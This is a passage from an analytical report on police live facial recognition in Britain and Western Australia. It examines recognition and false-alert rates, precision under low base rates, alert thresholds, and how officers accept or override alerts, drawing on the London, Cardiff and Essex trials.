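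The published results don't show how much each of these causes contributed to the gap, because they all changed at once. To separate them, the evaluators would need further runs that changed one thing at a time. They could replay the Chelmsford video through the version that the laboratory tested, then again with posed photographs of the actors taken on the day. If TPIR rose sharply in the first run, the likely cause was the software or its live processing. If it rose only in the second, the likely cause was the photographs. If it stayed near 51% in both, the cause was probably the footage itself or how the researchers counted. This would work only if somebody had kept the video, and Essex Police normally deletes footage from its deployments within 31 days.

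Until somebody does this, the two figures suit different purposes. The laboratory's figure is better for comparing Corsight with NEC, whose software recognised 89% of the volunteers on the same recordings at its own default threshold. The Cambridge figure is a better guide to how many wanted people Essex Police was missing in early 2025, because it comes from the force's own vans in Essex. The Southend replay is weak evidence for the same conclusion.

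The 50.7% figure may already be out of date. Since the trial, Essex Police has raised the minimum size of passing face the software will analyse from 50 pixels to 60, and the system now rejects watchlist photographs in which the face is less than 100 pixels wide. Better photographs should help recognition, but the stricter limit on passing faces could cause the software to ignore people it would previously have checked. Measuring the net effect would require another seeded trial.

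### Essex Police's explanation

Essex Police has said little about the gap in overall accuracy. Its public guide to the two studies says both showed that the algorithm "performs at a high level", but gives no overall TPIR from either. Its only explanation for missed matches is that both studies found an effect of environmental conditions. Those conditions probably explain some of the missed matches, but the guide does not say which ones differed in Chelmsford or how much they mattered. Jennings's assessment gives the laboratory's 89% but omits the 50.7% from its list of Cambridge results.

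The force has instead treated the disagreement as one about bias. Its spokesperson told Computer Weekly that one study had indicated a potential bias in correct identifications and the other had not (*Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*). After receiving the first study, the force paused its deployments because of the potential bias while it waited for the second. But a system that missed half the people it was looking for would still pass a test for bias if it missed the same share of every group.

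In November 2025 the force's ethics advisers sensibly told it not to ignore either study and to bring the two teams together to work out why their results differed (ecda, *Data Ethics Committee minutes*, 2025). Essex Police says it has adopted the committee's recommendations and has not favoured one report over the other, but its guide contains no joint explanation from the two teams.

### Consent and live policing

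Volunteers in a seeded trial agree to take part, but the people around them usually don't. The laboratory's volunteers gave informed consent to later tests of police facial recognition, and the Metropolitan Police keeps a record linking their names to their reference numbers so that they can exercise their data rights. The estimated 132,000 passers-by in the same recordings had no such choice. The laboratory held no identifying details about them and discarded any alerts they caused, but a different company's software still processed their faces years after they were recorded.

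University of Essex researchers who observed the Metropolitan Police's trials concluded that the force had not met the standard of informed consent in Britain's code of practice for surveillance cameras. Signs near the cameras told people about the technology, but many would have read them only moments before entering the camera zone. They had to decide "in a very short time-frame", according to the researchers, as quoted by Privacy SOS, an American privacy website.

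They also objected to mixing research with police work. People are entitled to decline to take part in a research trial by avoiding the cameras, but a police officer may see this as suspicious. Essex Police now says that avoiding a deployment is not, on its own, grounds for officers to approach someone, though people on its watchlist cannot opt out.

The London Policing Ethics Panel, an independent advisory body, raised similar concerns about combining a trial with an operation. The police replied that they had learned little from a trial using only volunteers. They had a point about realism, because testing volunteers as they walked through an empty yard would show nothing about crowds, and NEC's software did far worse on street video than on still photographs of the same people.

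But a trial can use a real crowd without a real watchlist. At Südkreuz the police looked only for volunteers, and signs showed other passengers how to avoid the test cameras. In the laboratory's 2022 trial, volunteers mixed with the public at real deployments but stayed off the operational watchlist. Either design can measure missed matches in street conditions without using the trial to arrest anyone.

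Studying what officers do after an alert, and whether the people they stop are still wanted, requires live policing, but such trials still need safeguards. The University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a ‘Wild West’ with inadequate safeguards* quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who co-wrote a study of such trials, on the technology's "huge capacity for misuse and overreach". A force can reduce this risk by measuring missed matches with a watchlist of volunteers, and listing wanted people only when it has a policing reason to look for them that day.

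## Counting false alerts when few passers-by are wanted

Police need a seeded trial to count missed matches, but they can count false alerts in ordinary work because each one appears on an operator's screen. The error rate then depends on what they divide that count by. After the Metropolitan Police's trials of 2018–19, the press reported that the software was wrong 81% of the time, while the force put its error rate at 0.1%. Both figures come from the same six deployments, but the first is false alerts divided by all alerts, and the second is false alerts divided by faces scanned. They differ so much because hardly anyone who passes a police camera is on the watchlist.

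### From error rates to precision

Suppose *M* people pass the camera and a share *b* of them, the base rate, are on the watchlist. The software correctly flags *M* × *b* × TPIR people. Another *M* × (1 − *b*) people are not on the list, and it wrongly flags *M* × (1 − *b*) × FPIR of them. Dividing the correct alerts by the total cancels out *M* and gives:

Precision = (*b* × TPIR) / (*b* × TPIR + (1 − *b*) × FPIR)

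This is Bayes' theorem applied to alerts. The table below works it out for a crowd of 10,000, using the National Physical Laboratory's estimate that NEC's software gives one false alert per 6,000 people with a watchlist of 10,000. The first two rows use the laboratory's TPIR for the same software. The last row shows the effect of a lower TPIR, using the rate at which Corsight's software recognised people in Chelmsford.

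| Listed people who pass | TPIR | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 89% | 4.45 | 1.67 | 73% |
| 1 | 89% | 0.89 | 1.67 | 35% |
| 5 | 50.7% | 2.54 | 1.67 | 60% |

The fractions are averages over many such days. The software, cameras and settings are the same in the first two rows, but most alerts are right in the first and wrong in the second because four fewer wanted people passed the cameras. With these error rates, most alerts are wrong when fewer than about one passer-by in 5,300 is on the list.

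The fall in TPIR has a smaller effect on precision. In the last row, the software misses about half of the wanted people instead of one in nine, yet precision drops only from 73% to 60%. A force that judged its system by precision alone could easily overlook the additional misses.

Lengthening a watchlist also leaves precision about the same, provided the people added are as likely to be in the area as those already listed. Doubling the list then roughly doubles both the number of false alerts and the number of listed people who walk past. Precision falls if police add people who are unlikely to come by, because their photographs can still match strangers.

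The London trials offer little evidence that a longer list produces more alerts. Fussey and Murray report that some of the planners expected it to and argued for much longer lists on that basis. The first Stratford deployment produced five alerts with a list of 489, and the first Soho deployment also produced five, with a list of 2,226. At the 2017 Notting Hill Carnival, where the force used an older algorithm, a list of 528 produced 96 alerts. The crowds and hours of operation also differed, so these counts are weak evidence of how the length of the list affects the number of alerts.

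### What happened to 42 alerts in London

Fussey and Murray watched the last six of the force's ten trials. The software raised 46 alerts, of which they set aside three that came before the street team was in place and one that repeated an earlier match of the same person. The remaining 42 ended in one of four ways:

| Outcome | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Officers rejected the alert and did not try to stop anyone | 16 |
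| Officers tried to stop the person but lost them | 4 |
| Officers stopped the person, and the match was wrong | 14 |
| Officers stopped the person, and the match was right | 8 |

Three different fractions from this table have been used to describe the trials.

Officers had the right person in eight of the 22 stops, or 36%. This figure matters most to anyone who might be stopped. It reflects the officers' judgement as well as the software's accuracy, because they chose which alerts to act on.

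Police confirmed 8 of the 42 alerts, or 19%, as correct. The 81% in the press reports is the share made up by the other 34. Identity checks showed only 14 of those 34 to be wrong, and nobody checked the remaining 20. Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, wrote that four out of five people identified as possible suspects were innocent, but the data don't support that claim.

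Officers rejected 16 of the 42 alerts, or 38%. Under the definition that Davies and colleagues used in Cardiff, that 38% would be the false positive rate, and the other 26 alerts would count as true, even though 14 of them led officers to stop the wrong person.

The 20 unverified alerts make up nearly half the total, so precision depends heavily on how many of them were right. It was 19% if none were and 67% (28 out of 42) if all were. The true figure is probably towards the lower end, because some of the errors were obvious. For example, two of the rejected alerts in Soho had matched people of different sexes.

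Other rejections were less certain to be correct. Officers dismissed two alerts in Soho after noting an age difference between the images. On the same day, officers in the van were leaning towards dismissing another alert for that reason, but a colleague had already left to stop the person and confirmed that the match was correct. In Romford, the control room rejected an alert, but officers on the street stopped the person anyway and found that the match was correct. Fussey and Murray therefore avoid the terms "true positive" and "false positive" in their main results and report only verified matches.

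Even the verified matches give an imprecise estimate. The 95% confidence interval around 8 out of 22 runs from about 20% to 57%, so officers could have been stopping the right person anywhere from one time in five to more than half the time. That interval accounts only for chance, and the trials also differed from one another. None of the five stops in Stratford was right, compared with two out of four in Soho and six out of 13 in Romford. The force tightened its watchlist criteria after Stratford and brought in reportedly better cameras after Soho, but the numbers are too small to show whether either change helped.

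Arrest counts cannot replace counts of verified matches. Alerts in Soho and Romford produced eight correct matches and led to eight arrests, but the two groups of people were not identical. The software wrongly matched one person in Soho who turned out to be wanted for something else, and officers arrested them. It correctly matched one person in Romford whose case the courts had already dealt with, and officers let them go.

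### Cardiff's count of operators' judgements

The Cardiff evaluation has many more alerts than the London one, but weaker evidence about whether each was correct. Davies and colleagues took the outcomes from logbooks in which operators recorded their decisions:

| | Old algorithm, to October 2017 | New algorithm, from October 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 2,710 | 146 |
| Operators judged correct | 94 | 38 |
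| Operators judged false | 1,962 | 72 |
| Unknown | 654 | 36 |
| Arrests | 4 | 14 |

Operators agreed with 3% of the old algorithm's alerts and 26% of the new one's, or about 5% and 35% excluding the unknown alerts.

The evaluation's overall total of false alerts appears to include the unknown alerts, although nobody had recorded a judgement on them. Davies and colleagues report 2,900 alerts across all events, including alerts on police staff whom the force had put on a test list, and classify 144 as true and 2,755 as false. The false count is about 700 higher than the number of alerts that operators judged false in the table above.

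An operator's agreement is also weak evidence that a match is correct. In the trials that Fussey and Murray observed, the Metropolitan Police used the same NEC algorithm, and officers were right about only eight of the 22 people they stopped. If Cardiff's operators had been right at the same rate, about 14 of the 38 matches they accepted from the new algorithm would have been correct. They may well have done better, since their settings and procedures were different, but we can't tell from a logbook of their own decisions.

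The share of alerts that operators accepted rose from 3% at the Champions League final to 46% at the Six Nations rugby matches, but the algorithm and the operators' experience may not explain all of the improvement. A European football final attracts many visitors from abroad, so a smaller share of the crowd may have been on the force's watchlist than at a rugby match in Cardiff. If so, precision would have risen somewhat even with the same software.

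### Dividing by alerts or by faces

Duncan Ball, a deputy assistant commissioner of the Metropolitan Police, said the force was "extremely disappointed with the negative and unbalanced tone" of the University of Essex study, Thompson reports. Fussey and Murray had sent the force a draft and offered it a right of reply, which it did not use.

The force preferred to divide errors by the total number of faces the software had processed, which gave its figure of 0.1%. If it counted all 34 unconfirmed or wrong alerts as errors, the software had processed roughly 34,000 faces. This measure is close to FPIR. A shopper can use it to judge how likely the software is to flag them by mistake as they walk past, and a force can use it to predict how many false alerts a larger crowd will produce.

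The share of scanned faces that trigger a false alert is a poor measure of whether the system works. Software that was switched off would score 0%, the best possible result. Counting missed matches as errors hardly helps. If five people in every 10,000 were on the watchlist, the switched-off software would give the wrong result for 0.05% of faces, half the rate that the Metropolitan Police gave for its trials.

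An officer looking at an alert, and the person whom the officer is about to stop, need to know the precision instead.

The same disagreement had begun a year earlier, when Big Brother Watch claimed in its 2018 report, *Face Off*, that 98% of the matches police had made nationally were false. ITPro's *Facial recognition technology is "dangerously inaccurate"* reported the group's finding that the Metropolitan Police's system in London was misidentifying innocent people more than nine times out of ten. Fussey and Murray believe the group reached the 98% by comparing the number of alerts, taken from published data and freedom of information requests, with the number of people whose identity police had confirmed on the ground. Others evaluating the technology replied that the right denominator was the number of faces scanned.

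Big Brother Watch reasonably divided by alerts, since its claim was about alerts. But its figure counts every alert that police did not confirm as false, as the 81% does, and it pools forces and algorithms whose results were very different. South Wales's old algorithm produced 2,710 alerts, while the Metropolitan Police's first three deployments together produced 104. A national percentage from that period therefore mostly describes one algorithm that South Wales Police had already replaced.

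Even so, the 98% was close to what operators in South Wales saw. They accepted only 3% of the old algorithm's alerts, and they used a looser standard than an identity check.

### Recent deployments

False alerts have since become much rarer, whichever denominator one uses. The figures below are police totals or, for the railway trial, Big Brother Watch's account of them. Where the total number of alerts is missing, the table gives a minimum, assuming that every arrest followed a correct alert.

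| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, September 2024 to September 2025 | More than 3 million | At least 972 | 10 | 0.0003% | At most 1% |
| Croydon fixed cameras, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | At least 174 | 1 | 0.0002% | At most 0.6% |
| Western Australia, June to October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |
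| British Transport Police, to June 2026 | 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |

London's Metropolitan Police attributed 962 arrests in a year to live facial recognition in its annual report of October 2025 (*Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer*, 2025). The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports ten false alerts from more than three million faces, a rate of 0.0003%, with eight of the ten involving people from black ethnic backgrounds. The next annual report was due around October 2026 (Statewatch's *England*, 2026).

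In a later statement, the force's commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, said there were 12 false alerts from more than three million faces "last year" (Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*). He was presumably referring to a different twelve months, but the rate is almost the same.

Officers did not stop four of the ten people in the annual report and spoke briefly to the other six, according to Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*. Officers therefore probably judged at least some of the ten alerts false without checking the person's identity. It would also help to know how many people disappeared into the crowd after an alert, and how the force classified those alerts.

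Big Brother Watch now makes a different criticism of the London figures, objecting to whom the police choose to look for. In *The Met Police's use of live facial recognition branded "chilling" by campaigners*, the group points out that most of the people the software flagged were not wanted for arrest. Precision can still be very high, because an alert counts as correct if the person is on the watchlist, and police also list people for other reasons, such as checking that they are obeying court conditions. If the group is right, the software raised more than 1,900 alerts, and only about 0.5% of them were false.

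Croydon's fixed cameras scanned 470,000 faces and raised one false alert, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. The Independent's *Facial recognition camera trial leads to 173 arrests for serious offences* (2026) reports 24 operations. One error is too few to give a reliable rate. The true rate could plausibly be more than five times as high, about 1 in 84,000, but that would still be far below the 2018–19 rate. The Met had not released its full evaluation when Statewatch wrote about the pilot in June 2026.

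Western Australia Police Force ran 100 deployments at 43 locations over about four months. Its *Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) divides nine incorrect alerts by all 1,380,882 faces to get 0.00065%, or about 1 in 153,000, which it presents as a sign of high accuracy. The same page gives a total of 292 alerts, so 3.1% of alerts were wrong (95% confidence interval about 1.6% to 5.8%).

Civil Liberties Australia, a campaign group, disputed the 0.00065% figure. Its chief executive, Bill Rowlings, accused the police of "severely gilding the lily" and proposed judging the system by how many of the 122 people arrested are later convicted, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report. He was right that we can learn little about the alerts from the percentage, but convictions would be a worse measure. A court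 may acquit somebody whom the software identified correctly. Police also have no reason to arrest most people whom it misidentifies, so the count would leave out those errors.

A better reason to question the total of nine is that the police figures leave at least five of the 292 alerts unexplained. The police report 122 arrests, 146 registered sex offenders whom officers spoke to, and ten people whose welfare they checked. Together with the nine errors, these account for at most 287 alerts, since some people may belong to more than one group. The police commissioner, Col Blanch, said that officers had spoken to all nine of the people wrongly flagged, so the errors may leave out alerts that officers rejected on sight. If the other five alerts were all false, 4.8% of alerts would have been wrong.

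Critics can also choose an unrepresentative rate. Snelling, writing for the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, repeated the group's warning that a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 100 false alerts in a crowd of 100,000. The arithmetic is correct, and 0.1% was the Metropolitan Police's figure in 2019. At the rate recorded in Western Australia, the same crowd would produce fewer than one false alert.

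### Why precision rose, and where it still fails

The fall in false alerts per face could explain the recent figures even if wanted people have become no more common on the street. In Western Australia, about one face in 4,900 produced a correct alert, so at least that share of the faces belonged to people on the list. With a base rate of 1 in 5,000 and a TPIR of 89%, the formula gives a precision of 15% when the false positive rate is 1 in 1,000, 52% when it is 1 in 6,000, and 96% when it is 1 in 150,000. Better algorithms and higher thresholds can both reduce false positives, and police totals do not separate their effects.

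Precision can vary between places even when the software stays the same. At the Perth Royal Show, Western Australia's police scanned 223,749 faces in three deployments and received 15 alerts, about one for every 15,000 faces. Elsewhere in the trial they received one for every 4,200 faces. Visitors to an agricultural show were probably less likely to be on the list. If the software raised false alerts at the same rate per face at the show as across the trial, one or two of the 15 alerts were false. That is about 10%, compared with 3% for the whole trial.

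The most extreme case is the trial on London's railways. After scanning 330,000 faces, the software had raised one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Its rate of false alerts per face was almost the same as in the Metropolitan Police's annual report, where at least 99% of alerts appear to have been correct. One alert is far too few to estimate precision, but the comparison shows why a force cannot assume that its alerts will be as reliable as another force's, even if its software makes errors at the same rate per face.

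## Setting the alert threshold

A police force has little control over how many wanted people walk past its cameras, but it can choose the threshold. The scores of correct and wrong matches overlap, so any threshold lets some wrong matches through, loses some correct ones, or does both. In the Soho and Romford trials that Fussey and Murray observed, the matches that identity checks confirmed scored between 0.56 and 0.83, and those that proved wrong scored between 0.55 and 0.60.

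The scores are not probabilities. POST gives 0.6 as the threshold in some police live systems, but a score of 0.6 does not mean that an alert has a 60% chance of being right. In Soho and Romford, seven alerts scored 0.55, and officers confirmed none of them.

### Recounting the London alerts

The Metropolitan Police used a threshold of 0.55 in all six trials, as the manufacturer recommended. Fussey and Murray list the score of every alert in Soho and Romford, which produced 37 of the 42 alerts they analysed. Anyone can therefore work out which alerts would have remained at a higher threshold:

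| Threshold | Alerts | Verified correct | Verified wrong | Rejected by officers | Person lost in the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (actual) | 37 | 8 | 9 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.56 | 30 | 8 | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| 0.58 | 17 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A threshold of 0.56 would have prevented three mistaken stops without losing any confirmed matches. At 0.60, officers would have mistakenly stopped one person instead of nine, and the share of alerts confirmed as correct would have risen from 22% to 67%. The force would have lost two correct matches, both with scores of 0.56. One was a person in Soho who said the courts had already dealt with the offence on the watchlist; officers arrested them for a lesser offence. The other was the Romford match that the control room rejected but officers on the street acted on anyway. At 0.62, every remaining alert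 would have been correct, but the force would have lost half of the confirmed matches.

These numbers are very small. At a threshold of 0.60, officers would still have stopped seven people, six of them correctly identified, but the 95% confidence interval for that proportion runs from 42% to almost 100%. Nobody checked the identity of the people in the two rejected alerts, and there are no published scores for the five alerts in Stratford. Scores are printed to two decimal places, so the two alerts shown as 0.60, one wrong and one rejected, may have scored just below the threshold. The officers' handheld devices in Romford also had no threshold and displayed possible matches below 0.55, so a stricter setting in the control room would not have hidden every weak match from the street team.

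The London data can't show how many more wanted people a lower threshold would have found, because the software kept no record of faces that scored below 0.55.

### Results by threshold in the laboratory

The National Physical Laboratory avoided this problem in its 2026 test by running Corsight's software at a lenient threshold of 35 and saving the best score from each appearance. It could then count the errors at any higher threshold. For the earlier test of NEC's software, Mansfield reran the same footage at five settings. The two suppliers' scales differ, so the table pairs thresholds that produced similar rates of false alerts. Both tests used a watchlist of about 180,000 images.

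| NEC threshold | NEC TPIR | NEC FPIR | Corsight threshold | Corsight TPIR | Corsight FPIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 45 | 93.8% | 1.20% |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 50 | 91.7% | 0.52% |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 55 | 89.3% | 0.17% |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | 60 | 86.7% | 0.05% |
| 0.64 | 79% | 0.00% | 63 | 83.1% | 0.00% |

Corsight's software had a TPIR of 94% at a threshold of 45 and no false alerts at a threshold of 63, so a police force could not get both results with a single threshold.

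Comparing suppliers at the same rate of false alerts is fairer than comparing them at their usual thresholds. Compared this way, Corsight's recognition rate was about four percentage points higher than NEC's at every false-alert rate except the most lenient. But the NEC figures come from its stricter face-detection settings. Its more permissive settings raised its TPIR at a threshold of 0.60 to 89%, so detection settings may account for much of the gap.

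The false alert rates at high thresholds are also less certain than they look. The National Physical Laboratory recorded 48 false alerts for Corsight at a threshold of 45, involving 27 volunteers. At 60 it recorded two, both involving the same volunteer, without whom the FPIR would have been zero.

The Cambridge trial in Chelmsford also compared several thresholds. At 55, the software recognised 50.7% of the people on the watchlist, and Essex Police says the researchers suggested using a lower setting. In the laboratory, lowering the threshold from 55 to 40 raised TPIR only from 89.3% to 95.4%. But when the force replayed its Southend footage at 40, the number of apparently correct matches doubled. The replay is weak evidence, but a larger gain in the field makes sense. With poorer light and older photographs, more of the correct matches would score just below the threshold, and a lower setting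 would recover them. A force therefore needs to measure the trade-off with its own cameras as well as in the laboratory.

### Longer watchlists need higher thresholds

Because false alerts rise with the length of the watchlist, a threshold that suits a short list may be too low for a long one. The laboratory observed Corsight's rates with 180,000 images and scaled them down for the shorter lists:

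| Threshold | 180,000 images | 18,000 images | 1,800 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1 in 83 | 1 in 830 | 1 in 8,300 |
| 50 | 1 in 190 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 19,000 |
| 55 | 1 in 570 | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 57,000 |
| 60 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20,000 | Below 1 in 100,000 |

The College of Policing, which writes national guidance for officers, suggests that FPIR should be below 1 in 1,000 in most operations. At a threshold of 45, Corsight's software would meet this guideline with 1,800 images but not with 18,000. The guideline is also loose, because Essex Police scanned 353,000 faces after resuming deployments this year and could have had about 350 false alerts, twice the total number of alerts it received, and still complied.

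Raising the threshold by 3.5 points roughly halved Corsight's false alerts in the test. At that rate, a force that makes its list ten times as long has to raise the threshold by about 12 points to keep the same FPIR. Going from 45 to 57 would reduce TPIR by about five percentage points, so the longer list would lead to more missed matches.

False alert rates for different list lengths are easy to confuse. Essex Police tells the public that the likelihood of a false alert at its threshold is "less than 0.2%", which it equates with fewer than one in 57,000 faces, although 0.2% is one in 500. The percentage appears to come from the laboratory's list of 180,000 images, and the ratio from the estimate for 1,800. The ratio is the relevant figure for Essex, whose lists are only a little longer than 1,800 images.

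### The national database threshold

Police who search the Police National Database with a stored image also rely on a threshold, and in 2024 they changed it twice. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, a December 2025 investigation by Wilding and Boffey, describes the changes using documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council. Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the order the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads". The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%.

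A Home Office minister's written answer to Parliament, *Police* (Jones, 2026), confirms that the department received the first findings in March 2024, ministers learned of the bias that October, and the final report arrived in April 2025. Neither her answer nor the Home Office's published summary mentions the reversal, so the account of it and the two percentages rest on the documents the reporters saw.

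The fall from 56% to 14% does not show how many useful leads the police lost, because a search that returns an innocent person also counts as a potential match. With no threshold, every search would return somebody. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory's test of the database's Cognitec software, suggests that many of the lost leads could have been wrong. When the laboratory raised the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80, the share of searches that returned someone when the right person was absent fell from 32.6% to 2.7%, while TPIR fell only from 99.8% to 99.0%. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but TPIR dropped to 91.9%.

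The laboratory used good photographs, though, and a database of 180,000 images instead of about 19 million. CCTV stills are often worse and probably score lower, so the higher threshold may have removed many correct matches in real investigations. The council could have checked this by sampling searches that produced a lead only at the lower threshold and counting how many led to the right person.

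There is a reasonable case for a lower threshold in this kind of search than on the street, because a trained user and an investigating officer examine every potential match and don't have to decide before someone walks out of sight. According to the council's documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. But nobody knows how many people the police questioned after a wrong match, and the lower setting restored a bias that the council had just acted to reduce. Pete Fussey, who co-wrote the University of Essex study, told the reporters that convenience was "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights".

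The public still can't tell which trade-off the police chose. The Home Office says the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the database, at "the operational setting used by police", but does not say what the setting is. In the laboratory's results, any threshold below about 0.80 gives a TPIR above 99%, and the FPIR at those thresholds ranges from about 3% to more than a third. The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use.

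### Who should choose, and on what costs

In the London trials, the police used the threshold the manufacturer recommended. A supplier can explain its scoring scale, but the right threshold depends on the force's watchlist, and the supplier doesn't bear the consequences of a mistaken stop or a missed suspect. The officers who use the system are also poorly placed to decide alone, because they see the leads they lose when the threshold goes up, while most of the harm from a false match falls on other people.

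A named senior officer who answers for the deployments should set the threshold, with advice from an independent evaluator. This would fit the findings of the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that the ICO audited five forces and called for clear senior oversight of facial recognition. The officer should state in advance how many extra false alerts the force would accept to find one more person on the list. A force might reasonably accept more false alerts when searching for a child in danger than when searching for someone who has missed a court date.

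Essex Police came close to stating how it weighed false alarms against missed identifications. After receiving the two conflicting studies, it consulted Paul Taylor, the national policing chief scientific adviser. According to Essex Police, he advised against going above 55, because the software would miss dangerous offenders, and against going below 50 without an exceptional need. He said the force could use 51, but that identifying 1.7% more people was "not necessarily worth" 0.23% more false alarms.

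The 0.23% false alert rate matches the laboratory's results for a list of 180,000 images. For a list of 2,000, the rate falls to about 0.0026%, or about nine more false alerts over the 353,000 faces scanned since deployments resumed. At the laboratory's true positive identification rate, the lower threshold would have found about three more of the listed people who passed the cameras. It would therefore have produced roughly three extra false alerts for each extra person found.

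Taylor's advice is defensible if the laboratory's false alert rate holds on the street, but that is doubtful. The rate implies about seven false alerts at the existing threshold, and Biometric Update reports that there were none. The Chelmsford and Southend results also suggest that a lower threshold might find more people on the street than it did in the laboratory. Both points favour a lower threshold, and a seeded trial at 50 and 55 would test them directly.

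According to ecda, the force's ethics advisers recommended regular testing to keep the threshold accurate. A new software version can change what a score means, so the force should review the threshold after every update.

Each deployment record should include the threshold, who approved it and the reasons for any change, along with the software version, face-detection settings and watchlist size. Essex Police already lists the threshold as part of its deployment records. The summaries on its website give the watchlist size for each deployment but not the threshold, although the same page says the force has used a threshold of 55 since August 2024. Publishing the score and outcome of every alert, without names or pictures, would let outsiders repeat the London recount for any force.

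Regulators need to see these records too. Emily Keaney, a deputy commissioner at the ICO, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that her office had learned of the national database's bias only the week before. The police had raised the threshold to reduce that bias, then lowered it again, more than a year earlier.

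## Observing how officers accept or override alerts

Police and regulators present an officer's review of each alert as a safeguard against the software's mistakes. Fussey and Murray explain that the Data Protection Act 2018 bars police from making a significant decision about someone by automated processing alone, unless another law allows it. But the review protects people only if officers reject most wrong alerts, and it makes the system less useful if they reject many correct ones.

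### In the control room

Fussey spent most of the six London trials he observed in the control room, often a van, where officers discussed each alert. He also attended briefings and debriefings, talked to the teams on the street, and checked his record of each alert with the force's technical evaluators. Fussey, Davies and Innes later combined this work with the Cardiff evaluation in *'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*, which reports more than 50 hours of observation in London and 35 in South Wales.

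An observer can see arguments and rushed decisions that a log of stops would leave out. But the officers knew the observer was there, which may have made them more careful than usual.

Officers had to decide whether each match was correct "on the balance of probability", meaning more likely than not. They accepted the first seven alerts that a street team could act on, and six of the seven were wrong. They first rejected an alert midway through the third deployment Fussey observed, in Soho on 17 December 2018, when the software matched a passer-by with a much older woman.

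| Place | Alerts | Officers rejected the match | Officers tried to stop the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford, June and July 2018 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Soho, December 2018 | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| Romford, January and February 2019 | 23 | 8 | 15 |

Fussey and Murray noticed officers growing more confident in their own judgement as the trials went on. But the share of alerts they rejected fell again in Romford, where officers on the street had begun to make some of the decisions themselves.

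### The presumption to intervene

Fussey and Murray describe a "presumption to intervene", a tendency to favour a stop when in doubt. Control-room officers sometimes radioed a description to the street team while they were still deciding whether a match was credible. This gave them time to think and gave the street team a better chance of keeping the person in sight. But every time the control room did this, officers tried to stop the person, even when the control room later rejected the match. The radio messages did not clearly distinguish between watching somebody and stopping them.

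At the second Romford deployment, officers in the van disagreed about a woman's match, which had a score of 0.56, and adopted a policy of intervening whenever opinion was divided. The street team lost her in the crowd, and the officers later decided she was not the person on the watchlist. Every such disagreement in London ended in a decision to intervene, according to Fussey and colleagues, but those in South Wales did not.

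The force had given street officers handheld devices partly so they could check the control room's decisions. The officers frequently overruled decisions not to stop someone but never rejected a decision to stop, so in practice the devices only added stops. At the second Romford deployment, street officers decided at least five stops, two correctly and three wrongly. Fussey and Murray write that the control room had rejected all three wrong matches, although in their notes on one of them they describe control room officers as too busy with the previous alert to deal with it.

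One of the three was a 14-year-old boy in school uniform. Five plainclothes officers surrounded him and led him by the wrists to a side street. The control room judged the match not credible, but only after the street team had acted.

A second officer's opinion reduces mistaken stops only if that officer can prevent a stop. Suppose, hypothetically, that two officers each independently accept 20% of wrong matches and 80% of correct ones. If both have to agree, they will try to stop 4% of the people whom the software wrongly matched and 64% of those it correctly matched. If either can order a stop, the figures rise to 36% and 96%. Practice in Romford was closer to letting either officer order a stop. Real officers looking at the same two photographs will tend to make the same mistakes, so the difference between the two rules would be smaller than in this example.

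### Two officers who ran

Two alerts in Soho, a day apart, show that a good outcome is poor evidence of a good decision. On 17 December, an alert with a score of 0.57 arrived when neither the radio nor the tablets were working. The officer judging it leaned out of the van, tried the radio again and then ran after the person, who had already crossed most of Leicester Square. An identity check showed that the match was wrong. When officers had time to compare the pictures, they saw that the person on the watchlist had moles and the person they had stopped did not, and that their eyes were different colours.

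The next day, one officer decided to dismiss an alert with a score of 0.63 because of an age difference, but a colleague had already run out to make the stop. Officers could not enlarge the picture on the system, and the radio was again working badly. The identity check led to an arrest, and the match was the only one confirmed that day.

Fussey and Murray argue that this success does not justify running out before the control room has decided. Officers rejected six of the other eight alerts that day and lost two people in the crowd, so acting on all eight immediately would probably have led to several mistaken stops. The officer who stayed behind also made a mistake, because watchlist photographs can be years old and an apparent age difference is a weak reason to reject a match unless the officer knows when the picture was taken.

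### Cameras, radios and briefings

The layout of the site could leave officers almost no time to judge an alert. In Stratford the street team stood beneath the cameras or a few metres behind them, so a person who triggered an alert walked past the team within seconds. The second deployment there produced one alert in ten hours, which matched a woman to a watchlist entry for serious firearms offences. She disappeared into the shopping centre before officers could react. They found her with the help of the centre's security cameras, and the match turned out to be wrong. Fussey and Murray recommend arranging a site to give officers time to judge an alert, even if that makes people harder to intercept.

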